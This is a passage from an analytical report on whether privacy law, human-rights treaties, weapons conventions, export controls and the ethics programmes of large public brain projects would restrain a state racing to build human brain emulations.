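### Recording from living people

At step 5 the ministry would need measurements from living tissue or living people, and here the norms work as intended. The Chilean paragraph would require a statute, the GDPR would require a lawful basis for handling health data, and both Recommendations call for consent. Ethics committees, which had little say over research on the dead, would have to approve the study.

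Old recordings might not be available for the new purpose. Under the American rules that the Congressional Research Service describes, researchers may have to go back to the participants for consent if the original form did not adequately cover the later project, unless the ethics committee waives the requirement. However, the revised rules exempt later research on identifiable data that HIPAA already governs, so a hospital might need neither new consent nor a waiver.

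Data from public collections are easier to get. BALSA's *AABC Consortium Data Use Terms*, which govern a large collection of scans of ageing brains, allow only academic research and other non-profit scholarship at a "non-profit or government institution", and forbid any sale or commercial use. These terms would exclude a company racing to emulate the brain, but a state laboratory would qualify if it could describe its work as scholarship.

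These norms would not stop a ministry that was willing to wait. The Toronto team needed only 35 patients, and a national programme could recruit thousands of well-informed volunteers. The norms would prevent forced or secret recording and let volunteers leave. This might delay the ministry by a year or two, which could seem like a long time in a race.

### Does an emulation have any rights?

Once the model runs, the concern shifts from the ministry's treatment of the donor to its treatment of the emulation, where the law allows almost anything. Legal systems generally recognise two kinds of person, human beings and bodies such as companies to which a statute has given legal personality, and software is neither. A legislature could give an emulation legal personality, as New Zealand's did for the Whanganui River in 2017, but no country is known to have done so.

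The neurotechnology texts don't fill the gap. The OECD text protects the person whose brain was copied, not the emulation. UNESCO's draft based its values on the dignity of "every human being", but its definition of neurotechnology included software, and it covered the technology's whole life cycle, through to "termination, disposal and recycling". The experts were thinking of worn-out implants, but applied to an emulation, those words would treat deletion as the disposal of equipment.

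The draft's scope covered the effects of neurotechnology on society, "including the emergence of new cognitive states". The experts presumably meant new states in people who use the technology. A lawyer for an emulation could argue that a mind running on a computer is also a new cognitive state, but that argument would probably fail.

Three imagined cases show what this means in practice. Two assume that scanning has improved enough for the donor to survive it, which may be physically impossible.

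**Questioning a living donor's emulation.** Suppose a diplomat volunteers for a memory study, and the team emulates her brain. Her government later wants to know what she told a foreign colleague. When she refuses to discuss it, officials ask the emulation.

The norms are strongest here because the victim is a living person. The emulation's answers are information about an identifiable person, and under recital 15 of the GDPR her protection should not depend on the technique used. The OECD asks governments to safeguard "other information gained through neurotechnology" as well as brain data, and lists "unconsented assessment" among the activities to prevent. Chile's paragraph is a weaker basis because the information came from a computer's activity rather than her brain's, but a sympathetic judge might accept it.

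The diplomat would have trouble finding out, because nobody has touched her or entered her home. The officials could also reload the file after every failed attempt, so that the emulation met each new trick without remembering the last one. If the emulation agreed to talk, that would not count as the diplomat's consent, because the law gives the data rights to her. None of these texts gives the emulation a right to refuse.

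**Copying a dead donor's emulation.** In a hypothetical case, a retired cryptographer leaves his brain to a national brain bank and signs a broad consent form. Twenty years after his death, a government ministry emulates his brain and uses a thousand copies of the emulation to work on breaking foreign codes.

Tissue law would have governed the slicing of his brain but not the images, because it covers only material that contains human cells. Estonia's ten years of protection would have ended long before. HIPAA's 50 years would still have been running, but HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it would hardly cover a ministry that already had the scans.

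His family might have a better case. The copies would remember his wife, his daughter and his former colleagues, and those memories could count as these people's personal data while they were alive. The GDPR could then protect everyone the cryptographer had known, but not him or his thousand copies. A regulator might order the ministry not to use the memories about his daughter, although nobody knows how to remove them from a working brain model.

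A sentence in the donation form would protect the donor most effectively. If he had written that nobody may emulate him, or that nobody may run more than one copy, a laboratory with a policy like Boston University's would have to comply. A ministry might still ignore the restriction, but its staff would have read it and would know they were violating it. Without such a sentence, the norms protect him less than any other donor, and the use made of his brain is the one that would make a state want to race.

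**Deleting an emulation at the donor's request.** A living donor changes her mind and asks the ministry to delete everything. By then her emulation has been running for six months, has made friends among the staff, and does not want to be deleted.

The existing rules favour a donor who wants the data deleted. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions that include some scientific research. The OECD principles mention deletion, and Chile's Supreme Court ordered it for Senator Girardi's headset recordings. All three treat the data as a record. If the emulation is conscious, deleting it would kill someone who has had six months of life that the donor never had.

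Refusing would also be bad, because the state would keep a complete copy of her memories against her will, and it might claim to care about the emulation's welfare mainly to keep a useful asset. A court could order the ministry to stop the program and seal the file, which would end the use of her memories without destroying the emulation. Neither side would get what it wanted, but the decision could be reversed if people later learned more about machine consciousness.

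It would be better to settle beforehand what withdrawing consent can realistically achieve, and the MRC Regulatory Support Centre advises researchers to discuss this with participants. For an emulation, researchers might have to tell donors that they can withdraw freely until the first run but not afterwards.

### Should emulations have protection?

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. Under his proposal, an emulated human should be treated as a human being, and an emulated mouse as a mouse, with simulated pain relief in any experiment that would hurt a real one.

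Anyone who thinks the brain's causal processes produce the mind should expect a computer that reproduces them to have a mind too. Sandberg's principle doesn't require certainty about that. People who protect an emulation that feels nothing lose some time and computing power, but people who fail to protect one that suffers could torture a thousand copies of somebody without noticing.

Some philosophers and neuroscientists reject the first step. John Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a brain on a computer need not produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure. They argue that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, however accurately it simulated a brain, but that the same model might be conscious on differently built hardware.

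Talking to the emulation wouldn't settle the dispute, because an accurate copy of a person who says she is conscious will say the same whether or not it is conscious. The ministry could also alter the model until it stopped complaining, and the change might remove the suffering or only the reports of it.

Others accept the uncertainty but dispute Sandberg's answer. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have pointed out that giving machines full rights would sometimes require sacrificing human interests for them, which would be a terrible mistake if the machines turned out not to be conscious. In a fire, for example, a rescuer might have to choose between a server room and a person. Copying also creates a political problem, because if each emulation had a vote, the owner of the most hardware could create a majority.

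These objections are stronger against immediate full citizenship than against basic protection. A state could ban torture, require a donor's specific consent to each copy and keep files instead of deleting them, without giving emulations the vote. The evidence doesn't show that emulations would be conscious, but it leaves enough uncertainty to justify precautions that impose little burden. More burdensome precautions are harder to justify, and they would do the most to discourage a race.

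### What protection would do to the prize

A state would race because it expected to own its emulations. A faithful emulation of an expert would get tired as the original did, but the state could reload a rested version every eight hours, so a thousand copies would provide 24,000 hours of work a day. The copies would never resign, and the state could switch them off when the work ran out.

Now suppose the law treats the copies as people. The owner may no longer reload them, since that would erase part of someone's life, so each works eight hours a day. If a quarter refuse the job, the daily total falls to 6,000 hours. The owner may not switch off those who refuse, so it still has to run all thousand. The running cost stays the same, so each hour of work costs four times as much. Schons estimates that one human-scale model needs 20,000 GPUs, so supporting each copy would also be very expensive,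 and the obligation would have no natural end.

Refusal to work might matter more than the cost. A weapons designer who agreed to donate his brain might feel differently about his work after waking up as software, and a thousand copies of him might all object for the same reasons. If the law protected them, the ministry would have to persuade them to work.

The ministry could reduce these losses by choosing its donors carefully. If a fervent patriot wanted to serve in a thousand copies, the copies would probably want to serve too, at least at first. Protection would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell how often someone has reloaded a file.

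The protection would also have to apply on both sides. If only one country protected emulations, it would have less to gain from winning but just as much to fear from a rival that treated its own emulations as equipment. Its generals might then argue that the protection was too dangerous to keep.

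## Do the norms reach military and secret programmes?

The science ministry in the last example ran its programme openly and claimed no defence exemption. A state racing for advantage would more likely give the work to its defence ministry or an intelligence agency, classify it and invoke national security. Several of the rules that restricted the science ministry would not apply to that programme.

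The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and recital 16 names national security as one of them. HIPAA lets hospitals give patients' records to federal officials for lawful intelligence work. The Common Rule's definition of research leaves out operations in support of intelligence or defence, and each agency decides for itself what counts as an operation. The OECD Recommendation has no defence exemption, but governments can disregard it because it isn't legally binding.

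Some domestic rules would remain. Since 1981 an executive order has required American intelligence agencies to document consent for research on people, and a federal statute bars the Pentagon from funding such research without consent, with narrow exceptions. But a president can rewrite the order, and Congress can amend the statute. Treaties are harder to change because other states have to agree.

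### The ban on experiments without consent

The strictest binding rule is in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the main global treaty on civil liberties. Article 7 bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It also says that no one shall be "subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". According to *Human Subject Research* (2018), which examines the drafting history, the negotiators included this sentence in response to the atrocities in Second World War concentration camps.

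Article 4 lets governments suspend some of the Covenant's rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but they may never suspend article 7. According to a handbook from the anti-torture network OMCT (2006), neither terrorism nor war justifies an exception. A government that put electrodes into prisoners' brains to improve its models would therefore break the treaty even during a war. Leaving the treaty first would also be difficult, because the Covenant has no withdrawal clause and the UN did not accept North Korea's attempt to leave in 1997.

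The Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, has issued an official interpretation of article 7 (reproduced in the Atlas of Torture). The interpretation calls for special protection for prisoners and for people who cannot give valid consent. UNIDIR's 2026 conference report warns that refusing is difficult in a military hierarchy, and that recruits from poor backgrounds may face coercion or tempting incentives. A programme that recorded the brains of its own conscripts would have trouble showing that they had consented freely.

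Article 7 is harder to apply to painless recording. Its sentence on experiments begins with "In particular", which makes such experiments an example of cruel or degrading treatment, so a government could argue that an hour in a scanner is not degrading and therefore not covered. The committee's view that the article covers mental suffering as well as physical pain weakens this argument, but some recordings cause neither.

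Enforcement is weak too. The committee complained that states' reports generally contain little information about experiments, and no state would report a secret one. Russia accepted the procedure for individual complaints in 1991, but the United States and China have not accepted it. Even where the procedure applies, a victim would have to find out what had happened to her before she could use it.

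### Which powers have ratified

The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* shows that the United States ratified it in 1992 and Russia in 1973. Britain, France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea are also parties. China signed on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified, although the Covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macao.

A state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but the detailed provisions do not bind it, as the campaign group Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains. However, China has accepted the same rule elsewhere, as a party to the UN disability convention. Article 15(1) of that convention forbids experiments on anyone without free consent, and Amnesty International's *The right to health and the question of consent* cites it alongside article 7 of the Covenant. Because the convention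 is about disabled people, it is doubtful how far this protects a healthy Chinese soldier.

The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that its main articles have no direct effect in American courts, and it has long denied that they apply outside its territory. The Human Rights Committee rejects that territorial limit. In an early comment on article 7, since replaced, it asked states to consider people abroad whom their experiments might affect.

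### If the donor is dead or willing

The differences in ratification matter less than they seem to, because an emulation programme needs a donor who is either dead or willing. Article 7 does not forbid an experiment if a well-informed adult has freely agreed to it, so a volunteer who wants copies of himself to serve his country could donate his brain without any breach. The Covenant's rights also belong to living people, so slicing a preserved brain would hardly count as subjecting someone to an experiment, whether or not the person had consented.

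Article 7 gives relatives some protection. In 2003 the committee found that Belarus had treated the mothers of two executed men inhumanly by hiding the execution dates and burial places. A state that secretly kept the brains of executed prisoners might violate their families' rights in the same way.

Article 7 would mainly affect step 5, when the programme records from living brains. Even there, a state could recruit volunteers, so a competent programme would not need to do what this rule, the strictest available, forbids. The rule would matter more if a government were so rushed or so worried about leaks that it preferred prisoners to volunteers.

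### Privacy leaves more room

Article 17 of the Covenant protects people from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. Governments may suspend this right, unlike those in article 7, but they would rarely need to. A state could pass a statute authorising the interference and then argue that it was not arbitrary, as it could with UNESCO's similarly worded limit on surveillance. Courts often defer to governments on security.

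Article 17 can reasonably be read as stricter than this. Under the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which are influential but not binding, any limit on a Covenant right must be read strictly and in favour of the right, and may not endanger the right's essence. On that reading, a law that let an intelligence agency copy every hospital's brain recordings would be hard to defend, but a law that covered a few hundred recordings and kept them secure might be acceptable.

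A state therefore has a reason to describe its work as data analysis. Article 7 applies absolutely if the state implants new electrodes in someone. But if it uses recordings that a hospital made years ago, nobody undergoes a new experiment, and the dispute falls under article 17, where the state can win. If the programme were secret, the patients would probably never know they had anything to dispute.

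### Would the weapons treaties apply?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bind the United States, China and Russia, and both apply to armed forces. Under their general-purpose criterion, a state may not hold any biological agent, toxin or toxic chemical for a hostile purpose. This criterion suits new technology because it does not depend on a fixed list of substances. It also limits quantities. For example, a laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not far more than the tests require.

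But an emulation is software, not a germ, toxin or chemical. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for UNIDIR, say that the two conventions would still cover capabilities that have "no justification for peaceful, protective or prophylactic purposes". The biological convention, though, applies this test to agents and toxins, and separately bans equipment for using them as weapons. It does not apply the test to military research in general, so the test does not appear to cover an emulation that a general staff used only to plan invasions.

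The conventions would cover one use of emulation but leave emulation itself legal. A state that used an emulated brain to test disabling chemicals for war would be developing a chemical weapon. Calling the product a police weapon would be a weak defence, because in 2021 the chemical convention's member states decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

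A new treaty could apply the general-purpose criterion to emulation, allowing emulations for medicine and banning them for war. But the same file could work on both dementia and naval tactics. Inspectors who found a tonne of anthrax could infer its purpose from the quantity, but they couldn't infer the purpose of a brain model from the rack of computers running it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

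Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

UNIDIR's conference report extends this duty to equipment that plays a part in carrying out attacks, including some brain-computer interfaces. It adds that some neurotechnology challenges the assumption that a weapon is merely a tool of human intention. An emulated pilot would challenge that assumption much more, since the pilot might have intentions of its own. But most of the work a state would want emulations to do happens further from the battlefield, as the table shows.

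| Use of the emulation | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Article 36 review |
|---|---|---|
| Testing chemicals for use in war | ban the weapon, not the emulation | yes, for the weapon |
| Flying armed drones or choosing targets | no | probably |
| Designing missiles | no | yes, for the missile but not its designer |
| Planning campaigns | no | doubtful |
| Breaking codes or analysing intelligence | no | only if the results feed directly into attacks |
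| Designing the next generation of emulations | no | no |

The last three uses are important to the argument for racing, and a state could pursue all of them without building a weapon. Even where Article 36 applies, the state conducts the review itself and has no duty to publish it. Reviewers must assess whether using the weapon would be lawful, but they need not consider whether developing it would frighten a rival into a race.

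In a 2025 post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, the researcher Anna Gielas notes that a global ban on military brain-computer interfaces has seemed disproportionate because it could delay treatments for patients. She discusses narrower bans and suggests the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model, since it outlawed one cruel type of laser but no others. States might, for instance, prohibit interfaces that directly control weapons.

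A similar ban on connecting emulations to weapons would be easier to negotiate than a ban on emulation, and it would not restrict medical research. But it would let emulations break codes and design weapons, so it would barely reduce the advantage of winning a race.

### UNIDIR's advice

UNIDIR's two publications are the fullest UN treatment of military neurotechnology, and neither discusses brain emulation or connectomes. The primer defines neurotechnology almost as the OECD does, but uses "stimulating" in place of "emulate". The conference report looks 25 years ahead, to people living permanently linked to machines. Schons's date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, falls within that period.

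The omission is understandable because armies have more immediate plans. Mantellassi and Madziwa list uses such as steering drones by thought, monitoring tired soldiers, speeding up training and detecting lies. Gielas writes that the United States and China are already field-testing interfaces. The later UNIDIR conference report describes the work more cautiously, as largely laboratory research and limited testing.

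Both publications do describe the motive for an emulation race. The primer warns that fear of falling behind could push states into an "enhancement race" in which they abandon ethical and legal limits. According to the conference report, uncertainty about rivals may be enough to make states seek an advantage faster than anyone can agree on rules. If these pressures apply to headsets for pilots, they should be stronger for a technology that could produce a thousand copies of a good weapons designer.

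The primer's recommendations are modest. It puts export controls first because commercial devices are spreading sooner than military ones. It then suggests adding neurotechnology to existing talks on cybersecurity and on AI in weapons, and keeping the biological and chemical weapons conventions open to developments in neuroscience. It calls a new process "premature for now". This approach is sensible for implants and headsets, but most of these talks probably wouldn't cover emulation unless an emulation controlled a weapon.

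The conference report followed a meeting in Geneva on 24 November 2025, less than two weeks after UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. It proposes four steps:

1. Monitor science more systematically and bring scientists into arms control.
2. Link human rights work with disarmament, either by writing guidelines for military neurotechnology or by extending the ones that the Human Rights Council has requested.
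3. Use existing disarmament forums, and audit how well current treaties cope with neurotechnology.
4. Help smaller states and outside experts take part.

The audit would be the best chance to put emulation on the agenda, if someone thought to include it. Guidelines for armed forces would also fill a gap, since governments wrote the current norms mostly for hospitals and companies. But guidelines drawn from human rights law would have the same weakness as that law when donors are dead or willing.

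As part of the third step, UNIDIR suggests that states voluntarily report research on neurotechnology with "potential military significance". This wording suits emulation better than the weapons treaties do, because it covers research long before a weapon exists. A government that honestly reported emulating a mouse brain might calm a rival that had feared it was emulating a human one.

Silence would be harder to interpret, because a state with no programme and a state with a secret one would both report nothing. Reporting would work better if governments also let foreign scientists visit their large imaging centres, which are hard to hide and have civilian uses to show visitors.

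### Brain data as a strategic asset

The conference report also advises governments to treat neurodata as a strategic asset, much as some already treat genomic data. In the report, one speaker defines neurodata to include the brain's structural characteristics, so a connectome should qualify. The options include strict rules on storage, access, reuse and transfers abroad, with special scrutiny when a foreign company's servers hold military data. The report also recommends detailed logs of who has handled each data set.

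Those rules could protect people by requiring hospitals to guard their recordings more carefully and preventing foreign agencies from simply buying them. The logs, like the OECD's traceability principle, could also expose misuse by a country's own defence ministry.

But calling brain data an "asset" could encourage a government to look for ways to use it. A ministry that believed the data would decide a future contest would want to collect more, keep it at home and stop publishing. Its rivals would do the same. The open data that now lets scientists see one another's progress would move into closed national stores, and each government would have to guess what the others held. The stored data would also be useful raw material for an emulation programme.

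In *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, Carter (2026) proposes that states protect the human mind as critical infrastructure. Her main concern is that someone could tamper with a brain-computer interface and alter its user's decisions. She contrasts a market-based American approach with a Chinese one that treats cognitive data as a national resource. In her test case of Singapore, she argues that regulators separately protect devices, networks and personal data, but none protects the user's ability to decide freely.

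Her proposal makes more sense for living users than for emulation. She defines "cognitive sovereignty" as the capacity to protect neural processes from outside interference, and says it can belong to an individual or a state. A person's claim to it might restrain a government that wanted to record their brain, but the government might also cite its own cognitive sovereignty to justify the recordings, saying it needed them to defend the nation's minds.

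Since April 2025 the United States has restricted transfers of bulk personal data to China, Russia and several other countries. The rule applies to human genomic data on more than 100 Americans and to health data on more than 10,000. Such thresholds make sense when the danger lies in comparing many people, but a single well-preserved brain might be enough for an emulation, so a rule on connectomes would have to cover data from even one person.

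### Do export controls touch connectomics?

US officials have considered export controls on brain-computer interfaces since November 2018, when, according to Baker McKenzie (2021), the Commerce Department listed them among emerging technologies essential to national security. In October 2021 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021). The bureau asked, among other things, whether interfaces could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Export Controls on Interface Technology Still Under Consideration*.

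The bureau held a two-day conference on the subject in February 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023) reports that officials thought the technology might give foreign governments a military advantage, while industry and patient advocates warned against restricting a technology with great medical promise. Mantellassi and Madziwa write that the European Union has also worked on controls for neurotechnology.

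No US export control written specifically for brain-computer interfaces is known to have taken effect. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a rule on "Critical Technologies Controls", but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) does not mention the interfaces in its description of the rule. Carter writes that US export controls increasingly constrain the spread of advanced neurotechnology hardware. That claim seems too strong as a description of controls on the interfaces themselves, but the government can also restrict sales to particular buyers.

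Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes such a case. An American company sold Chinese customers systems that record single neurons through electrodes in animals' brains. The customers were on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and the company had not obtained one. The bureau suspended the penalty on condition that the company submit an external audit of its export compliance on time and commit no further violations. Such systems would be useful at step 5, so an export control already applies to part of the emulation pipeline without anyone having had to define a brain-computer interface.

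In December 2021 the United States added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. It cited military uses of biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The United States could list a foreign connectomics laboratory in the same way and cut off its supply of American microscopes, chemicals and software.

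A rule limited to brain-computer interfaces would barely affect connectomics. The bureau describes an interface as a system that acquires and analyses brain signals and turns them into commands. Preserved tissue produces no signals, so the description excludes the slicing machines, electron microscopes and tracing software used in steps 3 and 4. Since 2024 the United States has controlled certain scanning electron microscopes that take and join up very large images, but only those designed for imaging computer chips. US controls on advanced AI chips would do more to delay a foreign emulation, because they affect the hardware for steps 4, 6 and 7.

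UNIDIR proposes export controls on interfaces, high-resolution neural sensors and AI models trained on neurodata. An electron microscope is not obviously a neural sensor, but an emulation could well count as a model trained on neurodata, especially if its builders had used recordings to adjust it. A government that adopted this proposal could prosecute anyone who exported a finished emulation without a licence, but the controls would not limit how many copies the government itself made at home.

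## Have ethics rules shaped the big public brain projects?

A state that set out to emulate a human brain would probably start from a brain research programme it already funded. The EU, the United States and China have all run large programmes with some ethics guidance. No ethics rule is known to have stopped a major line of research in any of them, but an EU funding rule kept military work out of the largest European project, and ethics staff there changed how some laboratories reported on their work.

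### The EU's civilian-only rule

The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, is the closest any government has come to a public emulation programme. More than 500 scientists and engineers in some 20 countries took part, and the EU paid about €400 million. The European Commission launched it with a promise to develop "the most detailed model of the brain", and its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years.

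The EU's research funding law at the time required the project to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, explains that applicants assess their own work against an ethics checklist. Their answers become part of the grant agreement, which the Commission can audit.

The condition still lets military partners join a project, according to the Commission's guidance, and lets the project develop generic technology that armies could also use, provided the research itself has a clear civil focus. A brain model built to study dementia would therefore qualify even if a defence ministry planned to use it for another purpose. In the mid-1990s the Commission recognised that half the projects in its research programmes had a strong dual-use dimension.

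Still, the rule meant that no defence agency could use the project's EU grant to pursue military aims, which is more than any of the neurotechnology standards has achieved. The rule came from the existing civilian focus of EU research programmes, not from neurotechnology ethics. It also restricts only that grant. Member states can pay for military brain research themselves, and since 2021 the European Defence Fund has paid for military research at EU level. Ulnicane asks how a laboratory with both civilian and military grants would keep the two kinds of work separate.

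The rule may not last, either. In July 2025 the Commission proposed opening the EU's next research programme, due to start in 2028, to dual-use work.

### Who watched over the project

The project devoted 4–5% of its EU money, or roughly €16–20 million over ten years, to research on ethics and society. An in-house team worked on foresight, philosophy, public consultation and legal compliance, and an outside board gave advice. Each research division also had an "ethics rapporteur", usually a scientist or manager, who wrote a one-page annual report on its ethical problems.

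Three former members of the outside board (Bringedal, Christen and Domingo-Ferrer) describe their experience in *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023), a collection of essays on the project. The project began with two committees, which had 15 members in total and vague instructions, and the members spent their first months working out what their job was. They concluded that one committee duplicated the work of local ethics reviewers, and in 2015 the two merged into one board of nine volunteers.

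The board helped set up a register of concerns and an ombudsperson role. But it never had an overall view of what personal data the teams were collecting or where the data went, so it dealt with whatever the project's coordinators and team leaders sent it. It therefore could not have told whether anyone was using scans donated for medical research to build an emulation. A classified programme would presumably show its advisers even less than this civilian project, which wanted ethical advice.

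The three advisers add that a project can become "too big to fail", which gives people a reason not to raise problems. They found no effective way to deal with this. In a race, the fear of losing would give people another reason to keep quiet.

### The opinion on dual use

In 2015 the in-house team began work on a formal opinion about dual use because it thought the civilian-only rule was too limited. It consulted scientists and outside experts. It also consulted 2,289 citizens in 12 countries, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*. The opinion came out in December 2018, when the project was already half over.

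Its main argument is that dividing research into civil and military misses many of the risks. Police can misuse brain research, for example, while an army can use it to treat wounded soldiers. *The Limits of Dual Use*, an article by members of the team in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the same case and urges regulators to look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. The opinion labels work in these areas "dual use of concern" if it could threaten people's peace, health, safety, security or well-being, or if it is done without responsible regard for such dangers.

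This suits emulation much better than the funding rule does. A thousand copies of a codebreaker would probably work for an intelligence agency, and a government that questioned an emulated dissident would have political reasons, but a civil ministry could run both programmes. The drawback is that people have to agree on what counts as a concern, and the opinion acknowledges that this will remain a matter of debate.

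The table sets their main recommendations beside what is known to have followed.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the project's own research for uses of concern | a working group, and a question in each division's annual ethics report |
| Ensure responsible use of the project's data and services | access terms that exclude military research, though these cite the EU funding law |
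| Consider conditions for partners that receive military funding | no conditions known |
| Teach researchers about dual use | workshops, lectures and online training |
| Create an EU body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential | no such body known |

The Human Brain Project carried out the recommendations that needed only meetings and training. Two others, which would have affected who could take part and who could inspect the work, have no known result. The project's list of publications (2023) includes an action plan for its earlier opinion on data protection but not for its opinion on dual use.

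*Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) is an insiders' account of the follow-up. Ulnicane co-chaired the working group, in which about 15 people met online for an hour every two months. The group kept its demands on rapporteurs "light" because they already had plenty to do. When rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues, they could get the predictable answer that there were no dual-use issues. Some researchers thought misuse was too remote to discuss, while others said anything can be misused.

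Two workshops in 2017 and 2018 seem to have worked better. The team chose laboratories whose research was more likely to raise concerns, kept the groups to about 20 people and focused on doctoral students and other junior researchers, who do most of the laboratory work. The scientists suggested discussing scenarios that read like science fiction, and this made it easier to talk about misuse without accusing anyone. Afterwards the laboratories changed how they reported the possible implications of their research.

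That change in reporting is the most concrete effect Ulnicane and colleagues describe. They give no example of a laboratory that dropped an experiment, withheld a result or turned away a partner. The workshops were confidential, so such cases may have gone unpublished. They also say that success in changing research culture is hard to measure.

This kind of training could matter more than its modest results suggest, because the field is so small that scientists could slow an emulation programme by refusing to join it. Some of the young researchers the team met admitted that they had never considered how anyone might misuse their work, and people who haven't thought about misuse are unlikely to refuse.

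### Partners and open data

The civilian-only rule applied only to what scientists did with the project's money. Civilian research in many universities overlaps considerably with research that military and intelligence agencies pay for, according to the opinion, as reported by Research Professional News. A scientist could improve a brain simulator under an EU grant and then use the same skills on a defence contract at the same university.

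Open results are an even bigger gap. The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, a data platform that the OECD cites as good practice. Its *General Terms of Use* (2020) allow only civil applications of its services, and its *Access Policy* (2022) excludes military research. EBRAINS can monitor and close accounts. For some data, it also requires users to sign an agreement not to share the data outside their institution and to destroy them after the project.

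The policy is weakest for the data most relevant to emulation. Anyone can download data from dead people's brains without an account, so EBRAINS doesn't know who has it. It's also unclear whether the military exclusion applies to downloads. The access policy counts data among the platform's services, but the general terms treat datasets separately and refer users to each dataset's licence. A standard open licence lets anyone, including an army, reuse the data as long as they credit the source.

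In the Human Brain Project's *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP*, one research division lists the risk that data and models it was about to make public could be misused with "no tracking". EBRAINS, the project's research platform, could require everyone to register, but a government could ask a friendly university to download the files. EBRAINS could keep the most useful data from a determined state only by no longer publishing it, which would also deny it to honest scientists.

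The ethics team's funding ended with the project in 2023. The team left behind training material and outline plans for an EBRAINS ethics committee. One contributor to Bitsch's collection warned that future users would struggle to find the training material, or see why it mattered, unless someone pointed them to it or made them use it.

Scientists did once force the project to change direction, but for other reasons. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its management and narrow focus in an open letter and threatened a boycott. A mediator recommended reforms, and the project replaced its leadership structure in 2015 and moved away from simulating a whole human brain towards building shared tools. The protest probably did more to slow European brain simulation than all the project's ethics work. It succeeded because the EU needed the field's cooperation and the critics could publicly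 refuse it. Both conditions would be harder to meet in a secret programme.

### The US BRAIN Initiative

The United States launched its BRAIN Initiative in 2013 with no civilian-only rule. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to provide about $50 million of the roughly $110 million planned for the first year, a larger share than the National Institutes of Health (NIH). IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, which ran the MICrONS mouse-brain project, is also linked to the initiative. Defence and intelligence agencies have therefore helped from the beginning to choose what to study.

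The initiative has produced plenty of ethical advice. In 2018, an NIH working group issued guiding principles asking researchers to pay attention to possible malicious uses of their tools, and advisers to the NIH director later published longer reports. In *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues (2025) searched for American policies on neurotechnology from 2013 to April 2024 and found eight relevant documents. Seven contained only recommendations, and the eighth was Colorado's privacy law, which is unrelated to the initiative.

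The review shows that the initiative's ethical debate had produced little binding policy in a decade. It does not show that American brain laboratories are unregulated, because its search was narrow and left out general research law. Patients and volunteers in these laboratories have the same legal protection as those in other medical research.

Some practices have changed. The NIH funds research on neuroethics, and some grant programmes ask applicants to discuss the ethical implications of their work. Several of the documents called for spending at least 5% of the initiative's budget on neuroethics, but according to Cabrera and colleagues, no fixed share exists. Five percent of the NIH's 2025 budget for the initiative would have been about $16 million, nearly as much as the Human Brain Project spent on ethics in ten years.

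The advice also doesn't extend to the work that would start a race. The reports linked to the initiative address only the projects it funds, and a working group that advises the NIH has no authority over the Pentagon. Only one of the eight documents, from the RAND Corporation, a think tank, focuses on military use. Among other things, it recommends that the Defense Department further study how useful and how risky brain-computer interfaces would be in operations.

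None of this appears to have limited connectomics. In 2023 the NIH announced $150 million over five years for work that includes its partial mouse connectome, so the planned funding covers both 2025 and 2026. The initiative does attach one firm condition to its research grants: scientists must deposit their data in archives that others can use. Like the OECD's open science principle, this requirement probably helps anyone who wants to build an emulation.

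Congress has restrained the BRAIN Initiative far more than the initiative's ethicists have. It cut the NIH's budget for the program from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, as a temporary funding law wound down. A government that feared losing a race to emulate the brain could reverse such a cut in a single budget.

### China's guidelines and its industrial plans

China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research in February 2024. They call for ethics review, informed consent, safety, fairness and protection of participants' data. Under the guidelines, researchers should also avoid interfaces that replace or weaken human decision-making, at least until the technology has proved better than people and society has accepted it.

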